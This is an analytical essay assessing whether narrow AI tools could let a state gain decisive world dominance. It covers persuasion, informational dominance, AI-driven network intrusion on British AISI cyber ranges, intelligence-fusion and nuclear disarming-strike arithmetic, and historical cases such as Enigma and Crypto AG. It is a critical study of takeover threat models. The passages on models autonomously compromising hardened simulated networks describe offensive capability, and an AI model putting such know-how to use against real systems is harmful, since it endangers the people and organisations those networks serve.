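Drexler expects people to have strategically decisive tools before they face a superintelligent agent. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* quotes him as finding it "extremely implausible" that high-level AI would appear without earlier AI that was "potentially decisive when employed by some group of ingenious, well-resourced human actors". He thinks anyone who pictures a fast takeoff in an otherwise ordinary world has either ignored how AI is developing or failed to imagine how people could exploit the intermediate stages.

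The same page quotes the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, who similarly expected the first AIs capable of "pivotal acts" (actions that permanently change the strategic situation) to reason about consequences only within certain domains. AlphaGo, for example, reasons about moves on a board but has no concept of the physical world. Some of the domains these first AIs reason about could still be broad enough for a misbehaving system to cause large problems.

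Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) presents advanced AI as a growing set of services that perform tasks for people, including the task of developing new services. AI research can then accelerate without any single program rewriting itself. Drexler argues that strongly self-modifying agents would probably emerge in a world "already in possession of general superintelligent-level capabilities".

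That gives less support to the narrow-AI scenario than the remark on Issawiki does. Together, Drexler's services are as broad as a superintelligence, and nothing in his model gives one state control of them all. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) gives a reason, based on Drexler's report, to expect more safety. Superintelligent anomaly detectors could notice a rogue AI, planning services could work out how to get rid of it, and research services could design weapons to fight it. If several governments had access to services like these, they could also use them against a state trying to dominate the others.

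Since 2019, general language models have taken on many tasks that Drexler might have expected separate services to do. A reader of *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (CAIS stands for comprehensive AI services) objected that AI was moving towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity. Drexler concedes that language models are very different from anything he anticipated, but he thinks his abstract model still fits. In his later review of *Reframing Superintelligence*, he says he never meant to dismiss worries about superintelligent agents, which he thinks could emerge fairly easily.

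The objection is strong against the claim that decisive AI will be narrow, but weaker against the claim that people will have decisive AI before a superintelligent agent exists, because a government can also use a general model as a tool. Drexler's more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity". If he is right, whoever has the most of this resource and the best means of using it could gain a lead while every system involved was still following instructions.

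### Turchin's kinds of narrow AI

*Narrow AI Nanny* contains the most detailed list of tools that might give a state this sort of lead. Turchin groups them by where their strength comes from.

| Kind of system | Source of its strength | Turchin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Data-driven systems | Large amounts of data, which make up for limited intelligence | Software that finds patterns in surveillance records; simulations that predict how people will behave |
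| Limited problem solvers | Better-than-human performance in one field | Code-breaking, control of drone swarms, weapons engineering, strategic games, expert advice |
| Tools for group intelligence | Better cooperation among people | Search assistants, shared planning maps, aggregated forecasts |

He adds AI that achieves informational dominance, which is really a result that several of these tools might produce together.

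Turchin's model for the data-driven kind is Palantir, an American company whose software searches large databases about people for hidden connections. Police in New Orleans used it to identify potential criminals from their social networks. Turchin claims only that a narrow AI capable of giving its owner a DSA might look much like Palantir, not that anyone designed Palantir to take over the world.

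Turchin thinks a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) would probably require several narrow AI systems. A program that plans military strategy needs a model of the world to test its moves. Somebody has to collect data for that model, and another system may have to translate real situations into a form the planner can handle. The plan is useless without weapons or some other means of carrying it out. The state also has to judge its rivals' strength when they are vague about it. Turchin cites the Soviet Union's statement in 1947 that the secret of the atomic bomb was no longer a secret.

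A combination of tools can fail in more places than a single tool. If a plan needs five systems to work as intended, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the plan has a 33 per cent chance of succeeding. Some of Turchin's tools could back each other up, which would improve the odds, but the planner, the model and the data all depend on one another.

Other writers hope or fear that one invention would be enough. A strategy paper that Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI could bring military dominance through "superweapons" such as advanced drone swarms, decisive cyberweapons or new electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics. Whoever developed these weapons would still have to produce enough of them, find the targets and avoid retaliation, which means much of Turchin's list would still apply.

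### Why an intelligence service

Turchin concludes that only a very large project could combine everything, and in 2018 he thought only the United States and China had the resources and determination for one. He considers a secret intelligence agency the most likely place for it in either country. By his figures, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic intelligence, had about 40,000 employees and a budget of around $10 billion. That made it comparable in size to Google, which had 72,000 employees, and it also had sensors, secret data and links to the armed forces that no company could match. The NSA could therefore achieve far more than a company could with an equally capable AI.

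He also thinks secrecy gives such an agency a permanent lead in knowledge. It can read everything outside researchers publish without having to publish anything itself, so it should always know at least as much as the public.

This argument was stronger in 2018 than it is now. It depends on the best outside researchers publishing their work, but AI companies now keep much of their work private, and their staff use powerful models before the public can. An intelligence agency can't catch up just by reading their papers. It would have to buy access, force the companies to cooperate or steal from them. Governments have ways of doing all three, so an agency could still end up with the advantage, but it might have to share control with a company that understood the technology better.

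Turchin sees political obstacles in the United States, citing public anger over Edward Snowden's leaks about surveillance and the campaign by Google employees against military work. He suggests that China's more centralised system might face fewer of them. He also says that searching public sources for the most serious projects is pointless because they will be secret. That may be true, but then a lack of evidence for such a project can't count for or against his theory.

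The greater difficulty is that he concedes most of his methods would provide only a major strategic advantage. He adds that a smaller advantage makes a takeover riskier, less certain and possibly more violent. Elsewhere he hopes that informational dominance could allow an "almost peaceful" takeover. These statements are compatible only if informational dominance is much more powerful than his other methods.

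### A thousand points of nuclear skill

Turchin gave an example of a narrow DSA in the discussion of Daniel Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). In his example, a program like AlphaZero chooses targets and plans nuclear strategy. Many companies could write such a program, but only the United States, Russia and China have large enough arsenals to benefit from it. If it raised its owner's nuclear "Elo rating" by 1,000 points, Turchin says, the first of the three countries to get it would have a temporary DSA, though he doubts that country would risk a first strike.

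Elo ratings come from chess. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. With D = 1,000, the power of ten is 10^(−2.5), or about 0.0032, and E comes to about 0.997. The stronger player should score 99.7 points in a hundred games. Against an opponent of equal strength, the same player would expect 50.

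A 99.7 per cent expected score means very little for a war, because chess players earn their ratings over many games and there is no series of nuclear wars from which to estimate anyone's rating. The developers could only rate the program on simulated wars. That rating would measure its skill at the simulation, and some of its wins might depend on mistakes in the simulation that a real enemy wouldn't share.

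Chess also has fixed rules. In the discussion under Mennen's essay, Turchin compared geopolitics to Go, and one reader objected that the set of possible moves in geopolitics is either undefined or extremely large. Another reader described the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, who uses computer models to predict the outcome of conflicts and recommended a treaty under which Israelis and Palestinians would share their tourism revenue. The reader doubted that a game-playing program would have suggested this unless a human had thought of it first. Turchin agreed that nobody could yet model all of geopolitics, but hoped that a smaller model might be useful.

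Nuclear planning also involves hidden information. Chess players see the entire board, but a nuclear planner may not know where the enemy's submarines are or who has authority to fire if the leadership dies. Programs can cope with some hidden information, and have beaten professionals at poker. But poker players know which cards are in the deck, while a military planner may face a weapon it didn't know existed.

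More skill may not help. In noughts and crosses, a perfect player can only draw against a competent one, so no program could build a 1,000-point lead over competent players. Nuclear war might be similar if each side can always destroy the other after being attacked. Turchin's assumption of a 1,000-point gap therefore presupposes that better planning can overcome this ability to retaliate, which he would need to show.

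Finally, the formula leaves out the winner's losses. A chess player who wins with only a king and a pawn left gets the same point as one who wins without losing a piece, but a government that "won" a nuclear war after losing most of its cities could hardly dominate the world.

The program could be dangerous even if it gave no advantage. Another participant in the discussion of Turchin's example noted that a country's leaders would only have to trust its advice. They might start a war on advice no better than chance, like warriors who charge into gunfire because a witch doctor has told them they are bulletproof.

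### Persuasion on its own

Persuasion is perhaps the most attractive candidate for a single decisive ability. Someone who could change enough minds wouldn't have to defeat armies, because they could win over their commanders.

Turchin writes that "in some sense, a world takeover using AI has already happened" if one counts the efforts of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used personal data to target voters and worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign. He treats the case as a demonstration that narrow AI can be used to win global power by manipulating elections, though he also calls it a reckless gamble based on a small, temporary advantage.

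The evidence for this is poor. A commenter on Mennen's essay quoted a *New York Times* report on the company's earlier work for Senator Ted Cruz. A former Cruz aide and another consultant said the company's psychological models had proved unreliable. In one early test, more than half of the Oklahoma voters it had identified as Cruz supporters preferred another candidate, and the campaign stopped using its data after the South Carolina primary.

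The reader also accused Turchin of circular reasoning, since his main evidence that the model worked was Trump's victory. Turchin replied that he was only discussing a possibility, and conceded that the victory might not be strong evidence given the company's earlier failures. His paper the following year was much less cautious. Even if the model had swung the election, its owner would have gained influence over one government, until the next election at most, while rival campaigns hired their own programmers.

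Experiments now support AI companies' claims that their systems are persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople or elite competitive debaters did. The researchers then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each over their careers. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points. The AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5), almost twice the canvassers' effect.

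These results may understate what AI could do in a real campaign, because a program, unlike a canvasser, can talk to millions of people at once. But the people in the experiments had agreed to the conversation. Most voters can ignore a message, and a general who receives an unexpected argument for surrender will probably question its source. Changes in attitude can also fade, or have no effect on what people do.

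Sotala's condition is useful because defences against persuasion include more than individual scepticism. Governments can block foreign services, and opponents can use their own AI to argue the other side. If both parties in an election have equally good persuaders, much of the advantage disappears. A persuader that works on voters is also less useful against a dictatorship, where the people to convince are few and suspicious. Beating 19 canvassers falls far short of Bostrom's standard for a superpower, which would require the AI to be substantially more persuasive than the rest of civilisation combined, including all other AIs.

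Persuasion is not obviously a narrow skill either. A system has to know a great deal about the world to argue with a stranger about almost any political issue, answer unexpected objections and work out what the other person cares about. Code-breaking and image analysis fit Turchin's idea of narrow AI much better.

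## How AI could expose a rival's secrets

Turchin's hope of an "almost peaceful" takeover depends on informational dominance, which has a loose and a strict sense in *Narrow AI Nanny*. In the loose sense, a state learns far more than usual about its enemy, such as where all its nuclear weapons are and which codes would disable them. In the strict sense, the state constantly monitors everything its enemy does, and the enemy can't have any secrets. Turchin adds that the state might learn all its enemy's secrets "with guaranteed preservation" of its own.

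To dominate, a state has to read its rivals' messages while keeping its own secret. If two states could read all of each other's messages, they would be equally exposed. Each would see the other's attack coming and know which of its own weapons the other had found.

Turchin thinks informational dominance has to come before the rest of a decisive strategic advantage, because a state can't be sure it has one until it knows what all its opponents can do. He suggests spyware in every computer, quantum computers that break codes, "quantum radar", and robots the size of a grain of salt hidden in the enemy's headquarters. He also mentions computing with loops in time, which may be physically impossible. Hardly any of these are narrow AI. AI would mostly help plant the spyware and interpret what the state collected.

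### Information advantage and decision dominance

Armed forces use similar phrases for more modest aims. *Information Dominance* (Libicki, 1997), a paper for the US National Defense University, defines the term as enough superiority in information to give its possessor military dominance. Libicki then gave reasons to doubt that the idea means much by itself. One air force can keep another on the ground, but knowing a lot about an enemy doesn't stop the enemy from knowing a lot too. A simple force also needs less information than a modern one. In Somalia, American troops could see objects from great distances, yet their adversaries understood the politics better.

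A related American term, "information superiority", covers both reading an adversary's information and protecting one's own. A course syllabus published by RESDAL, a Latin American network of defence researchers, defines it as maintaining a steady flow of reliable information while exploiting an adversary's flow or cutting it off. The US Army has since dropped the term, and its doctrine manual *ADP 3-13* (2023) instead uses "information advantage", which means using, protecting and exploiting information more effectively than the enemy does. The manual warns that such advantages are often temporary and that the enemy is seeking its own.

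"Decision dominance" is mainly about speed. *AFC's Murray talks leading modernization, decision dominance* (Olderog, 2021) reports a speech in which General John Murray, then in charge of modernising the US Army, said he wanted commanders to sense, understand, decide and assess faster than any adversary. A commander could do that against an enemy who still had plenty of secrets. A journalist at Breaking Defense was sceptical because an earlier Army programme had promised that troops would "see first, understand first, act first", and he called the claim to understand first the most hubristic part.

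Turchin's version goes much further than any of these. To achieve it, a state would have to collect signals and images, get past encryption or into networks, combine what it found, predict what its rivals would do, and protect its own secrets throughout.

### Collecting signals and images

A modern state can collect far more data than its analysts can examine. Libicki listed cameras, radar, infrared and radio receivers in space and on aircraft, along with microphones and seismic sensors on the ground. AI can process every image and recording, then pass the few interesting ones to a person. It can also detect a small change at a site that no analyst had a reason to check.

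However, software can't recover what no sensor recorded. A courier who carries a message by hand leaves no radio signal, and a satellite camera can't photograph the inside of a tunnel. Sensors may also record an object without revealing its purpose. In Libicki's examples, a pick-up truck with a gun on the back looks much like one carrying machinery, and a peasant in a field may or may not be working for guerrillas. He thought sensors could help only modestly with such cases, which call for human informants.

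A rival can exploit these limits by hiding equipment, moving it, keeping radios silent or building convincing fakes. According to an outline of its intelligence plans published by DVIDS, the American military's media service, the US Army expects adversaries to attack sensors and networks, mask their activities and spread false stories. It also expects the validity of the data to be "uncertain and variable". More sensors would make hiding harder, but they would also give a rival more places to plant false evidence.

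### Getting past encryption

Turchin suggests that "cryptographic supremacy" might be enough to win a third world war, because one side would become transparent to the other. His model is the breaking of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Modern encryption is much harder to attack in that way. A common 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a machine that tested a billion billion keys every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

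Better AI doesn't change that arithmetic. An AI might find a mathematical shortcut that human experts have missed, but nobody can count on that. Large quantum computers would be a more definite threat to some methods of exchanging keys. Governments have known this for a long time, though, and in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published quantum-resistant replacements. A state that had stored its rivals' old messages might still decrypt them one day and learn a great deal about those rivals' past.

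Getting around encryption is usually easier than breaking it. The sender and the recipient both need to see a readable message, so a spy with access to either computer can read it without breaking the cipher. Libicki thought in 1997 that technology increasingly favoured defenders, partly because cryptography helps people keep secrets, and that attackers would have to rely on mistakes, oversights and luck. But AI has become very good at finding mistakes in software, which helps attackers.

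### Getting into networks

Much of the best public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in 2023. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a person or program can attack without harming anyone. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from first exploration to complete control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

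In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to finish this range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", a range no model had solved before.

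AISI also measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time, with length defined as how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The estimates for these two models are rough because they completed nearly all of the longest tasks, and there were only six of those.

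These ranges were easy targets in that they had no active defenders and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who thought Mythos was getting too much attention, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on several cyber benchmarks without causing the same stir. That is a reasonable complaint about Anthropic's publicity, but two companies reaching the same level at about the same time is not reassuring for people who run networks.

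On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached this level, the first of its models to do so (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra on 3 September with extra protections against misuse, and called it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (*Safety overview*, 2026).

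This was a company's judgement of its own product, but AISI's next test supported it. In December, AISI published results from "Zero Energy", a range that took five months to build and had stronger security and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that weren't cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

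At that price, a thousand runs would cost about $170,000, which is trivial for an intelligence agency. A small country or a criminal gang could also afford this if it got a similar model without safeguards, so the low cost does not by itself favour a superpower.

The Zero Energy results may not apply to a real foreign ministry. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of the network's standard protections, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems sooner than AISI intended. Automatic security software was running, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models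 crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling", and Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

The missing security team matters more for espionage than for sabotage, because a spy who sets off an alarm will probably lose access to the source, while a saboteur may already have done the damage. Informational dominance would require a state to stay undetected inside its rivals' most important systems for months or years, and none of AISI's tests measured that.

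A rival could also keep its best secrets off networks that outsiders can reach. Haigh advises organisations to disconnect services that don't need the internet, watch the rest continuously and remove old systems that nobody can maintain. Isolation can still fail. Stuxnet, the sabotage program that Turchin cites as a weapon for disarming an enemy, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. But somebody probably had to carry it in on a portable drive, so the attack took physical access as well as skill with code. Isolation also slows a rival's own work, so a government that has to conduct its business on paper is worse off even if no outsider reads its documents.

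The Astra models are general-purpose language models, so a state that used them for hacking would be closer to Drexler's picture than to Turchin's. Specialised cyber software might give the same advantage, but the most impressive public results so far have come from general systems.

### Combining sources

A state that has collected signals, images and stolen files still has to find the important ones. This can be hard even with accurate AI tools, because what an intelligence service looks for is usually rare.

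Suppose a state wants to find 100 hidden facilities among a million sites. It uses a classifier that correctly flags 99 per cent of the hidden facilities and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the innocent sites. The classifier will flag 99 hidden facilities and about 1,000 innocent sites, so only about 9 per cent of the sites it flags will be hidden facilities.

The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

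Before the search, the odds that a given site is a hidden facility are about 1 to 10,000. An alarm from the classifier multiplies those odds by 0.99/0.001, or 990, which raises them to about 1 to 10, so most alarms are still false. If a second, independent source is equally accurate and also flags the site, the odds are multiplied by 990 again, to about 98 to 1, and the site is almost certainly a hidden facility.

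This depends on the sources being independent. The table shows what happens under different assumptions.

| How the state searches | Hidden sites flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Two independent sources, both must agree | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Two independent sources, either is enough | Nearly 100 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Both must agree, but half of the false alarms fool both | 98 | 500 | 16% |
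| Both must agree, and the rival has built 900 good decoys | 98 | 883 | 10% |

Two photographs of the same roof can mislead an analyst in the same way. A photograph and an intercepted message are more likely to be independent, unless the rival has staged both. A decoy that looks right and transmits the right sort of radio traffic defeats the rule, because it triggers each source as often as a real facility does. In the example, 900 such decoys undo nearly all the benefit of the extra source. The decoys might be expensive, but they are worth building if they cost less than what they protect.

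Requiring both sources to agree also means missing two facilities instead of one. The additional miss makes little difference if the state only wants a good estimate of its rival's strength, but it is very serious if the facilities contain nuclear weapons and the state plans to destroy them all.

Even the single classifier reduces a million sites to about 1,100, which a team of analysts could examine one by one. If earlier intelligence had narrowed the search to 10,000 sites that included all 100 facilities, the same classifier would give only about 10 false alarms, and 91 per cent of its alarms would be real. So AI helps an intelligence service most when it already has good sources and experienced people, as Turchin argued.

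Armed forces are already buying AI for this kind of work. The Pentagon is spending billions of dollars on AI, data integration and battlefield networks to speed up its commanders' decisions, according to Army Times. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. Annett and Giordano point out that such systems increasingly determine which data count as valuable and which options a commander sees. A software mistake could therefore hide evidence from the person meant to review that evidence.

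MINT Lab's *AI in War and by the Military*, a review of research on the subject, repeats a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that human reviewers who face too much data may simply press "accept" again and again. If they did this with a classifier like the one above, they would be wrong about nine times in ten. The review also criticizes the lack of research evidence about real deployments, and names one study of the Israeli army's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza as a rare exception. Intelligence agencies reveal even less than armies, so outsiders can't say how well the agencies' tools work.

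### Predicting what a rival will do

Turchin writes that whoever had the better simulation of the world "would win". AI could help to predict routine behaviour. If an army always moves fuel before an exercise, software trained on data from many exercises can warn that another is likely when the fuel moves.

Wars and crises are much less routine, and the same information can fit more than one interpretation. In an example from the U.S. Army's manual, an enemy platoon moves into an assault position. A company commander may think the main attack is starting, while a battalion commander with other reports may think the move is a feint.

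The rival's leaders may also not have decided what to do yet, in which case there is no decision for a spy to discover. An undecided president may change course from one day to the next because of an argument with an adviser. Complete access to the government's files would show the options and perhaps the president's mood, but the state spying on it would still have to guess what the president will choose.

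Tests suggest that language models are not yet a good substitute for the people they imitate. According to MINT Lab's review, Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared human experts with language models in war games. The models resembled the experts overall but differed on key actions, and their choices changed with the framing of the game. Newer models may do better, but it would be hard to know because serious crises between great powers are rare and no two are much alike.

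A rival that suspects someone is predicting its moves can make itself harder to predict by limiting decisions to a few people who meet in person, preparing several plans at once, or choosing between them at the last minute. All of these have drawbacks. For example, a government that withholds information from its own officials will make more mistakes.

Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, suggests a different approach, in which a force uses AI to act so quickly that its opponent has few options left. An opponent with few options is easier to predict. This is a much smaller claim than Turchin's, because it concerns winning an exchange that has already begun, and the opponent can keep its other secrets.

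### Staying unread

A state gains little from uncovering its rivals' secrets if they can uncover its secrets too. Better hacking tools don't solve this problem, because they may help everyone.

Suppose two equally skilled states each have a probability p of getting into one of the other's important systems. The chance that a particular state gets in while the other fails is p(1 − p), which is never more than 25 per cent. If attacking becomes so easy that p is 90 per cent, the chance falls to 9 per cent, because both states will usually succeed. One-sided access is likely only if one state is more skilled than the other. If the stronger state succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the weaker one 10 per cent, the stronger state has one-sided access 81 per cent of the time.

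Even that gap may not be enough for the dominance Turchin describes. If dominance required one-sided access to ten pairs of systems and the results were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 12 per cent. In practice the results wouldn't be fully independent, because many systems run the same software. A single unknown flaw might open all of them, so the chance could be closer to 81 per cent.

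Software that both sides use creates a dilemma, though. If the leading state's AI finds a flaw in it, the state can tell the manufacturer, but then its rivals will get the repair too. Or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it, which leaves its own companies and many of its own officials exposed. It might quietly repair only its most sensitive systems, but each organisation that receives the repair increases the risk of a leak.

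Defenders are already using the same tools as attackers. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in using recent models to find flaws, and Anthropic launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software when it announced Mythos Preview. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) discusses the writer Drew Breunig's argument that if a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone keeps paying for it, a defender has to spend more on finding them than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

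That would favour rich states, but not only the richest one. A government only has to match what a superpower is willing to spend on a particular system, not its entire budget. The defender also has the complete source code and can test its network without hiding, but it has to repair everything it finds, and large organisations are slow at that. Haigh tells them to fix serious flaws within hours, which suggests that many still take days or longer. Mythos and Astra have probably helped attackers most against organisations like these, and attackers may have their best chance of an advantage before defenders catch up.

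AI also gives a state more to protect. The U.S. Army's manual warns that an enemy can impair automated systems through "data poisoning", or feeding them false or harmful data. Annett and Giordano add that an adversary can steal data or manipulate the models themselves. A central system that combined all of a state's intelligence would be an extremely valuable target, because a thief who got into it would learn what the state knew and how it had found out.

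Even the best software can't stop an authorised employee from leaking secrets, as Edward Snowden did, or prove that nobody is listening. A state that finds a spy knows it wasn't secure, but a search that finds nothing may have missed a skilled spy. No state could therefore honestly promise its leaders the "guaranteed preservation" that Turchin's definition calls for.

### Enigma and the U-boats

Turchin's main historical example is the bombe, an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing designed to attack the German Enigma cipher. Polish mathematicians had broken earlier versions of the cipher and passed their methods to the British in 1939. Code-breakers at Bletchley Park guessed a phrase that a message probably contained, such as a standard opening in a weather report. The bombe ran through the possible Enigma settings and rejected those that contradicted the guess, which left a few for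 people to check. In today's terms, it was a very narrow tool that depended on clever people and on the habits of German operators.

Turchin writes that code-breaking machines gave the Allies informational domination over the Axis. He thinks the code-breakers probably knew they were ahead, because the Axis never mentioned having similar machines and would have adopted harder codes if it had understood what such machines could do.

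The naval war complicates both claims. In February 1942 the German navy gave its Atlantic U-boats (submarines) an Enigma machine with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of positions to test by 26. The Allies lost nearly all access to the U-boats' messages for about ten months. They recovered it in December, after British sailors took code documents from a sinking submarine. The Germans had made the change as a precaution, without knowing that anyone had broken the old system, which shows that a rival can end an intelligence advantage without discovering it.

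German naval code-breakers could also read many of the messages that directed Allied convoys for much of 1942 and the first half of 1943. The British took a long time to realise this and replace the cipher. So for most of 1942 the Germans had better intelligence in the Atlantic, even while Bletchley Park was successfully reading other German traffic. Turchin's argument that the Allies could know they were ahead fails here, because the Germans' silence about code-breaking is also what we would expect if they were succeeding at it.

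The harm done by the blackout is difficult to estimate. Allied shipping losses were terrible in 1942, but many of the ships sunk were sailing without escorts off the American coast, where the U-boats had begun attacking in January, before the change of machine. Better intelligence couldn't have protected those ships when there were no escorts to send.

Historians disagree about the wider effect for similar reasons. Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence, estimated that code-breaking shortened the war in Europe by at least two years and perhaps by four. Sceptics reply that the Soviet army would still have worn down the German one, and that the United States would still have had an atomic bomb by the summer of 1945. John Ferris, who wrote the authorised history of Britain's signals intelligence agency, thinks popular accounts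 overrate Bletchley's contribution. Hinsley's figure assumes that the Allies would have done nothing else to make up for the missing intelligence, so I am more confident that code-breaking shortened the war than I am about the number of years.

Even if Hinsley was right, the Allies still fought for five years after Bletchley's first wartime successes. They won with ships, aircraft and armies that the intelligence helped them use well.

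### Crypto AG

The Crypto AG operation came closer to long-term informational dominance. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to governments. In 1970 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and its West German counterpart secretly bought the company and had many of its machines built to produce codes they could break. The Germans left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The company had sold equipment to more than 120 countries by the time journalists in the United States, Germany and Switzerland exposed the operation in 2020.

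The Crypto AG operation met both of Turchin's conditions unusually well. For decades, the United States read the secret messages of dozens of governments that had paid for the company's products, and most of them had no similar access to American messages. Yet the United States didn't dominate the world through the operation, or even get its way with many of those governments.

One reason is that the Soviet Union and China, the most powerful rivals of the United States, didn't buy the machines, so the United States learned most from the operation about countries that were already much weaker than it was. A decisive strategic advantage would have to hold against those two rivals as well.

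Access to a government's messages also revealed only what that government knew. Iran was a customer, but the revolution of 1979 still took Washington by surprise. The Shah's officials hadn't foreseen it either, so their messages contained no warning for the Americans to read. After the revolution, American intelligence could follow some of the new government's communications while Iran held 52 Americans hostage. That helped the negotiators, but the hostages remained in Iran for 444 days.

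## Whether knowing where the weapons are is enough to disarm a nuclear power

A state that could read all its rivals' messages would still have to deal with their nuclear weapons before it could dominate them. A country with a second-strike capability can retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It could therefore ruin whoever defeated it, which makes this capability the main obstacle to a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) over any nuclear state. Removing it would take a counterforce strike, an attack on the enemy's weapons and command system rather than its cities.

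The political scientist Daryl Press, in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (2023), explains why a disarming strike is hard. Nuclear weapons are small enough to hide, and each one is so destructive that missing even a few could be catastrophic for the attacker. Missile defences let some missiles through, so weapons that survive the strike can probably reach their targets.

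An attacker could stop retaliation by finding and destroying the victim's weapons, killing or cutting off the people who give the orders, or shooting down the missiles the victim launches. It can combine these methods, so none has to work perfectly. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* adds that shelters could reduce the harm from a retaliatory strike, and that the threat of retaliation may not deter a dictator who doesn't care how many of his own citizens die.

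### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has N weapons, and the attacker finds and destroys each one with probability r, independently of the others. Then

expected survivors = N(1 − r)

chance of no survivors = r^N

If the target has 200 weapons and r is 99 per cent, the attacker should expect 2 to survive and has about a 13 per cent chance that none do. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require an r of about 99.97 per cent, or about one miss in 4,000 weapons.

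Small arsenals are much more vulnerable. Against 20 weapons, the same 99 per cent chance of destroying each one gives an 82 per cent chance of destroying them all, so a state that could disarm North Korea might still be far from able to disarm Russia. A DSA also has to hold against every nuclear rival at once. If the United States had a 90 per cent chance of disarming Russia and an independent 90 per cent chance of disarming China, it would have an 81 per cent chance of disarming both.

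The probability r covers destroying a weapon as well as finding it. Missile silos are easy to find because they can't move, so countries have relied on concrete and steel to protect them. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that this protection is failing. According to their own summary of the article, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the chance that a warhead from an American submarine would destroy a hardened silo has risen from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent today. Press also estimates that two warheads from land-based Minuteman III missiles had a 79 per cent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and have about a 96 per cent chance now, which works out at 80 per cent for each warhead.

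Planners used to assign no more than two missile warheads to each target, because the first explosions could wreck warheads that arrived later. Press says better accuracy has greatly reduced this problem. The table shows what extra warheads would achieve against 200 silos whose locations the attacker knows exactly.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Chance of no survivors if each warhead works 80% of the time | Chance of no survivors if each works 90% of the time |
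|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.03% | 13% |
| 3 | 600 | 20% | 82% |
| 4 | 800 | 73% | 98% |

Perfect knowledge of the silos is not enough by itself, but it comes close if the attacker also has several hundred accurate warheads. Lieber and Press are right that silos have become a poor way to protect missiles from a surprise attack, at least if the missiles stay in them until the attack arrives. This change comes mostly from better guidance and has little to do with narrow AI.

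### When one mistake affects every weapon

The formula r^N treats the attack on each weapon as independent of the others, but an attacker's failures are likely to have common causes. A faulty batch of fuzes could disable hundreds of warheads, and a false assumption about how the enemy moves its launchers could produce wrong locations for all of them.

An attacker might have a 99 per cent chance of knowing where all 200 weapons are and a 1 per cent chance of having been deceived about every one. On average it would still destroy 99 per cent of them and leave 2. But it would have a 99 per cent chance of leaving none and a 1 per cent chance of leaving all 200. If it instead had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each weapon, its chance of leaving none would be only 13 per cent.

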